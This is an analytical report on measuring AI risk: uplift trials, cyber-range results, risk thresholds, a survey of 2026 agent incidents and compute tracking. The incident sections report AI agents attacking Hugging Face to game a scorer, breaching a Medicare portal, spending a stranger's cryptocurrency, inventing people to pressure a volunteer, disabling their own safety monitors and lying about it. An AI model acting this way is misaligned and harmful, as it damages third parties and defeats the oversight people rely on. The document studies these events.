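Scientists could forecast disease from an ozone reading. They calculated how much more ultraviolet light a thinner ozone layer would let through, then used skin cancer rates from places with different amounts of sun to estimate the extra cases. Fallout scientists made similar calculations from radiation readings, although they disputed how much harm low doses caused. AI researchers have no accepted way to turn a test score into expected harm, so nobody can estimate how many more people would be hurt if the best model's time horizon doubled.

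For misuse, the calculation would look roughly like this:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

A capability test mainly helps estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, which also depends on the attacker's skill, materials and opposition. Most tests do not estimate the other quantities needed to calculate risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

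The same failure rate can mean very different amounts of harm. Suppose two chat services each handle 10 million requests a year, and both models give a harmful answer to 5% of dangerous requests. If one request in 100,000 is dangerous on the first service and one in 10,000 on the second, the first will give 5 harmful answers a year and the second 50. Yu and colleagues combined benchmark results with estimates of how common dangerous requests are in real use, and found tenfold differences between systems with similar scores. They also used data on the cost of each failure to estimate that a medium-sized platform would lose around 10,000 dollars a year. This method works for everyday harms, which happen often enough for people to count them and add up the costs. For a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers have to get the numbers from experiments or opinion.

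### Novices in a biology laboratory

The most direct experiment is an uplift trial, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others attempt it without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest one so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and advised on its design but did not control the design.

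From June to August 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. The participants received only safety training. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling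 of the odds of success.

The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. When the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, and the interval includes 1, which would mean AI had no effect.

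The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple dose-response relation between AI use and success. The evidence is fairly weak because participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help. A proper test would randomly assign people different amounts of access.

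These results make it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 raised success at a typical task by much more than 2.6 times, but they do not show that models released a year or more later would be useless to a novice. The mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, so a high score does not guarantee much practical help, and a still higher score on the same benchmarks would be poor evidence that a model helps more.

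Some of the obstacles will probably shrink as models improve. The researchers note that specialised biology systems have since reduced errors such as suggesting a wrong DNA sequence. Manual skills such as keeping samples sterile seem harder to teach through text, yet AI appeared to help most with cell culture, which relies on them. Only a repeat of the trial with current models could show how much has changed. Even a repeat would not measure the probability of a successful attack, because the trial provided the laboratory and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

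### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Cyberattacks are easier to test, since a model can carry out every step itself. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has built two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The other, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system.

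| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The later results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). Completion rates don't show partial progress. AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps, and the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22.

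Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%, and six in ten with 26% to 88%, so the newer version's lead on The Last Ones could be luck. Its success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier count of two successes in ten for GPT-5.5. It also reports that GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's separate expert-level tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, so the two models ranked differently on the short tasks and the long attack.

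The ranges are easier to attack than a well-defended organisation. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders try to stop it, and it is not penalised for setting off alerts. At a 30% success rate, ten independent attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success, but on a real network the first failure might alert someone who then shuts the attacker out. But the tests may understate what models can do with more computing. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and thinks performance would have kept improving beyond that. It is adding active defences to its ranges, and says the present evidence does not show how models would fare against defended systems.

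### Harmful actions nobody requested

In a cyber range, the tester tells the model to attack, but to study loss of control, researchers also need to know what a model does without being told. On 28 September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target trusts and will install. According to TNW's report on the tests, which were run with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

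By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings may be correct, because AISI looked at one kind of misconduct in one kind of situation, while OpenAI used a wider set of tests. But neither gives the rate of misconduct in ordinary use, which depends on how often a model encounters situations that can lead it to break the rules.

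The rate probably also depends on the instructions. In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents access to the open internet in two of its cyber challenges. It counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action there in 122 attempts, according to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled. OpenAI points out that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have been a cause. Testers could measure the effect of clearer instructions by running the same challenge with and without them.

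### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

AI developers have to decide what to do before anyone can calculate the harm. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, Critical, covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or carry out whole attacks on well-protected targets.

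In September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the model broke out of the protected area in which a web browser runs and executed commands on the computer itself. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. Demonstrations like these are good evidence for a capability threshold, since one success proves that the ability exists. They don't show how often Astra would succeed or how much damage would follow. OpenAI also carried out the investigation itself.

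In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. In a small trial described in the model's system card, people who used Opus 4 to write plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Opus 4 was also one of the models in the laboratory trial that summer, where the benefit was much smaller and may have been zero. Written plans may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, although the two trials set different tasks.

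In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's policy as an attempt to measure catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe. Evaluators use test results and other signs to assign a model to a level. The levels are ranked, but level 4 does not mean twice the danger of level 2. The policy defined a catastrophe as, for example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by a model. Kasirzadeh objects that it gave no rigorous reason for those figures. She adds that several models, each below a threshold, might together cause a disaster that none could cause alone. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but ranking models by ability still does not measure how much risk they pose.

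*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples of other industries that set limits on risk itself. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant unacceptable if its chance of killing a member of the public is above 1 in 10,000 a year, and broadly acceptable if that chance is below 1 in a million.

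A limit of this kind for AI might be a maximum increase in the chance that terrorists acquire a biological weapon. It would force a company to state how much danger it is willing to impose on others, which a capability threshold does not require. But the limit is only as reliable as the risk estimates compared with it, and companies would have a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies or, preferably, regulators first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level, and use those capabilities as the thresholds for most decisions. This is sensible, but someone still has to estimate the risk at each level of capability.

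### Estimating the missing link

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The survey connects a test score to a probability of harm, but it does so through expert opinion.

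The laboratory trial gives some reason to distrust such opinions. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters predicted that 27% of participants with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual rates were 5.2% and 6.6%. The trial was too small to rule out that AI doubles the completion rate, as they expected, but they clearly underestimated how hard the work would be for both groups.

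Researchers can also split an attack into steps, measure the uplift at each one and combine the results. But the steps are not independent, since someone who can do one laboratory task is more likely to manage the next. If AI makes each of three tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, multiplying the ratios gives an uplift of 2.9 for the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues fitted a model to their data and estimated an uplift of only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. A risk model could easily be wrong by a factor of two before anyone has estimated how many people would attempt an attack or how many would die.

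### Whether defences matter more than capability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. Someone planning to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a persuasive email, but a marketer may ask for the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most of the protection outside the model, in email filters, browser security and checks on people who order biological materials. They would measure the balance between attack and defence in each field instead of measuring only the ability to attack.

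The laboratory trial fits this view well, because models with impressive scores gave novices little measurable help. The cyber ranges fit it too, because they leave out the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor consider most important. However, in their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for large effects on the world, and say they plan to turn their own set of benchmarks into an early warning system.

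Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. They expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations take a long time to adopt it, but they acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers do not have to wait for that. The essay is a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their view of the labour market but thinks that AI's unforeseen abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited because they knew their own systems best.

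They concede that AI could upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. They also say freely available models are only months behind the most capable ones. Defenders have adapted to better attack tools in the past, but it is less clear that a small hospital could do so within a few months.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a broader argument against the theory, disputing that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. The group expects much faster progress. If it is right, there may be little time to build the defences that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

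Their preferred measure would also be hard to obtain. To track the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, for example, researchers might compare how quickly organisations repair newly found flaws with how quickly attackers exploit them. That would require data from thousands of organisations, some of which would be reluctant to disclose breaches, and from attackers, who keep their activity secret.

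### Why loss of control is hardest to test

Experiments on misuse reproduce part of a real attack, such as growing cells or moving through a network. For loss of control, researchers can reproduce only the early stages, such as a model exceeding its instructions. In the feared disaster, the system would also have to avoid detection, obtain resources and keep resisting attempts to shut it down. Nobody can safely stage all of this, and even a realistic rehearsal would involve today's systems, while much of the fear concerns more capable ones.

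Astra's rate of 29.2% cannot be converted into a chance of losing control without also knowing how many similar opportunities arise in real use, what share of attempts safeguards miss, and what share of the missed attempts people cannot reverse. A rate of zero would not be very reassuring either, because models can recognise tests. OpenAI acknowledged in a September 2026 revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

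Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that further research could settle the question. They expect a system that follows orders too literally to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with major ones. A deceptive system could pass those early trials, but they consider this an engineering problem and think advances in AI will also make deception easier to detect.

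The AI Futures Project objects to treating speculative risks as a separate, lower-priority category. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a speculative risk, the asteroid 2024 YR4, supports that objection, because astronomers issued a warning about it without waiting for certainty. The astronomers also knew which observations would settle whether it would hit Earth and roughly when their telescopes could make them. Researchers who disagree about loss of control have not agreed on any observation that would settle their dispute.

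## Incidents in which AI systems caused or attempted harm

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or attempted harm. Incidents happen in the real world, so they offer evidence to people who distrust staged experiments, and a count of them is the nearest thing AI has to a count of leukaemia cases. In 2026 there were suddenly many incidents to count, and most of the reports came from the companies whose models were responsible.

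### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

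Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as written. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were looking for a way to fool the scoring program, which they wrongly expected to check how they had reached their answers. Most already had an answer the program would have accepted, so the attack did not raise their scores.

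The known damage was limited. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had accessed several credentials and some internal datasets. The company said it had found no sign of changes to its public models. OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

The attack began on 11 July. Hugging Face detected and stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

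Ten days is quick, but there were earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents in training leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 5 July, security staff responded to an outage that agents had caused, and their repairs unintentionally deleted the messages. Those leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The ozone scientists of 1983 also held separate parts of the evidence without knowing it, though they worked on different continents.

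METR's account is the most independent available, but it has limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates to investigate and could remove non-public information. METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges worrying, while drafting the report, that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stands by its conclusions. The team had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, all on a small scale. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for fuller investigations, in which outsiders could interview staff and rerun the models involved.

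### The Medicare portal

The Australian case caused less damage and took much longer to become public. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names that were not public, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

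Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed a government inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September.

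ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* quotes the company's explanation that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". Most of the delay came before OpenAI had noticed anything. The Australian government was also wary of publicity. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

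Officials also described the agent's other activity differently over time. In September the deputy prime minister said its dealings with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In the later account, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Australia therefore had either one incident or two, depending on whether a failed attempt counts.

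### Other disclosures

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September.

OpenAI now has a public page for such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports under the company's new disclosure rules. By mid-October there were 19 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data.

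The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two more cases. One agent, told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, switched off alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. Other companies have reported incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

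| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI | Late September |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | September, by OpenAI | Mid-October |
| Hugging Face | From 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| AISI's cyber test | 25–28 July | 28 July, by AISI | 4 August |
| Disabled monitors | 3 and 6 October | Not given | 20 October |

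Disclosure was fastest when the victim could detect the attack or a tester was watching its own network. It took months when the developer had to find the event in old records.

### Ten runs in 122

Unlike most incident reports, AISI's account of its July cyber test includes the number of runs without an incident. In 122 runs covering seven models, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people or organisations, all of them in just 10 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

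Ten in 122 is 8.2%. A standard formula for the uncertainty in such a proportion is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval is (0.0977 ± 0.0512) / 1.0315, or 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average rate combines models with very different results. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, out of 43 that used it (21%, with an interval of 11% to 35%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs, and the remaining five models had none in 44. If AISI had used only Mythos 5 and the model had behaved the same way, the overall rate would have been more than twice as high.

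The formula also assumes that the runs were independent, but they were not. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unsanctioned actions were part of a single line of activity. The true uncertainty is therefore greater than the interval shows.

Even a precise rate would apply only to this test, which ran with the developers' cyberattack filters off. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules, although some agents also misbehaved with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure how far the agents believed the scenario was fictional. None of these conditions apply when someone asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet, so the rate in ordinary use is presumably far lower.

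But the rate of harmful incidents is not zero. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and cancelled a stranger's place. Even a low rate would produce many such incidents if people gave agents enough tasks.

### Counting what gets reported

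Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many tasks agents attempt in ordinary use, so outsiders can't turn a count of incidents into a rate. Any estimate depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the nineteen published incidents in OpenAI's own review came from, say, two billion runs, the rate would be about one in 100 million. But *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining far more cases. If 20,000 of those came from the same two billion runs, the rate would be one in 100,000, a thousand times higher. Many of the cases may turn out to be trivial, and some belong to other companies, so neither figure is a good estimate.

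There is also no settled rule for what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be counted as one incident or 700. AISI stresses that its 19 actions "were not separate incidents". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts press articles into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies a company's warning about its future products as a hazard. The distinction is reasonable, but adding the two categories together would count warnings as well as events.

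Databases built from news reports, such as the AI Incident Database, a public archive begun in 2020, also depend on what interests journalists. After a dramatic case, editors look for similar ones and report small events they would once have ignored. In September 2026 Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting incidents, and the first six reports appeared within two weeks. The sharp rise in published incidents that month therefore reflects disclosure more than how models were behaving.

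Disclosure remains largely the developer's choice. Fortune (2026) found no American law that required OpenAI to report these events. It quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who wants legislators to extend existing transparency laws to cover them. Until they do, a company that discloses its incidents will look more dangerous than one that withholds them. OpenAI's long list may partly reflect a more thorough search.

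Researchers can look for incidents without relying on the companies by searching social media for users' complaints about misbehaving agents. This can catch cases like the fitness class, which no developer's test would have found. These searches are useful for finding cases to investigate but poor for measuring trends. If the number of users doubles and each becomes twice as likely to post about a problem, the count quadruples without any change in the models. Users also exaggerate, misunderstand what an agent did, or don't notice it.

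The two October cases add a problem that no database can fix. OpenAI also saw several agents launch software with monitoring switched off. If agents sometimes disable the systems that record their misconduct, fewer recorded incidents could mean better behaviour or worse monitoring. Most of the 19 incidents on OpenAI's page date from May and June. After the summer, OpenAI blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring. Blocking access should reduce the number of incidents, while more monitoring should reveal more of them, so the counts from before and after these changes cannot be compared.

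### Pauses, a shelved model and an accord

OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack and delayed some of its largest training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in training models for release. In late September it paused all training and testing of its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests and some riskier training for several weeks.

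The political response was milder. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Australian government set up a taskforce and plans an AI safety law for 2027.

These steps followed the incidents, but the incidents may not have caused all of them. OpenAI says it tightened its safeguards in response to the attack "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". In early August it had paused some internal work on Astra because of a judgement about the model's ability, as it could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour in internal tests, where it did not reliably stay within its permitted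 scope, and not because of an incident or a capability score.

The September pause is a clearer case because two news agencies attributed it to specific incidents, though they disagreed about which one mattered. Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

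Some people inside the companies may have changed their minds earlier. The commentator Andrew Curran, quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, says that attitudes among people he knows at the labs began to shift in June because of what they saw in internal tests. This is only his impression, but the shift he describes came before the public alarm. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack for METR, was surprised by the case even though she already worked on AI risk full-time. In a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she lists what surprised her and calls the case "a major warning shot".

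Incidents probably moved outsiders more than benchmark scores did. The Medicare breach is the best evidence because it did so little harm. The responsible agency rated its impact as low, yet within days of the announcement the breach had led to a forensic investigation and a complaint from a prime minister to OpenAI's chief executive. It is hard to imagine a benchmark result prompting that response. A break-in has a victim, and people can understand it without knowing what a time horizon is. Even so, *Information Age* writes only that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for its law, which suggests that ministers were already considering one.

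Many people saw the same incidents and rejected a slowdown. Trump vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" AI, and The Korea Times reports that he has urged the industry to police itself, on the advice of executives such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. These positions are consistent if one thinks companies can fix these faults as they find them, and the limited damage so far gives that view some support.

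The restraint did not last long either. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that by 19 November, less than two months after the reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2. That day Anthropic sold shares to the public and raised more than 81 billion dollars, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. Their organisation, the Center for AI Safety, had led a statement, now with over 1,000 signatories, against the company's risk-taking.

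In late November, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* lists the year's incidents among the reasons for growing concern, along with rapid gains in the models' abilities. On 30 November, the leaders of both companies again asked for stricter rules, citing their own pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*).

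## Computing power, chips and electricity as physical measures of AI

Incident counts depend on what companies look for and disclose, and test scores depend on the test. The machines that developers use to build AI are easier to observe because they occupy land, draw electricity and give off heat. Their work can also be measured in a fixed unit, the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the number of these operations a developer uses to train a model. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and some governments now use it to decide which developers must follow stricter rules.

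### Counting the operations

A language model reads text as tokens and processes them using its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a standard language model, therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

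Meta trained Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, cites the same figure from Austria's regulator. For models that use only part of their network for each token, only the active parameters count.

Companies often keep these numbers secret, so outsiders may start from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed, and the share of that speed the chips actually reach, which is typically 30% to 50% in large runs. Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this method to ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 that took about 2,500 chip-days to train:

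2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

If the hardware is secret too, Epoch can estimate the model's training compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This method assumes that compute predicts capability, so its estimates can't be used as evidence for that relationship, and Epoch advises researchers to exclude them when studying it.

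Epoch grades its estimates by how far off they might be. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "confident" estimates, 10 for "likely" ones and 31 for "speculative" ones. For a confident estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the interval runs from about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25, which spans the EU's legal threshold of 10^25. For a speculative estimate, such as Epoch's for GPT-4, the top of the interval is nearly a thousand times the bottom. The best ozone instruments, by comparison, are accurate to about 1%.

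The figures for recent closed models are worse or missing. In mid-2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI had released that model a year earlier. Epoch also estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would put the largest run of mid-2026 at about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders can't tell whether growth had slowed or companies had stopped releasing enough information, and they have no reliable public figure for GPT-6 Astra or its closest rivals.

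### Chips, cooling fans and permits

Outsiders can also track what companies buy and build. Chip sales give the broadest view. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The number of chips rose by about 65% in three months, but their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster. Analysts therefore convert chips into equivalents of a common model, Nvidia's H100, and by that measure Broadcom shipped 2 million.

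Epoch AI studies individual data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so the amount of cooling equipment indicates how much power they can draw. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The water flow stated in a permit implied almost exactly the same capacity.

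Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows how analysts combine images and company filings to estimate the power capacity of a single site, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee (xAI is now called SpaceXAI). An image from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. A company filing gave 210 MW for the servers in the first group of chips, and Epoch adds 14% for other computing equipment, for a total of 239 MW. An estimate based on the chillers alone would have been about a sixth lower. By June 2026 the site's estimated capacity had reached 946 MW, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

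In September, Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre by power on Epoch AI's list. In the 6 November update of *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), it is second to Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which is estimated at about 1,037 MW. The order is uncertain because Epoch expects only about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That margin puts Colossus 2 between roughly 680 and 1,320 MW, and New Carlisle between 740 and 1,450 MW. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause a larger error. Epoch once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size.

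Electricity is a poor guide to computing power when the chips differ. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has a power capacity of about 170 MW, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. That is 18% of Colossus 2's power capacity, but the Huawei site has only about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power because its chips perform fewer operations per watt. An agreement that limited only electricity would favour whoever had the most efficient chips.

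### What the images cannot show

Epoch estimates that its list of data centres covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Data centres below 100 MW are easy to miss, and Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Outsiders can only partly repeat the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the satellite images. The firm SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies and does not publish it.

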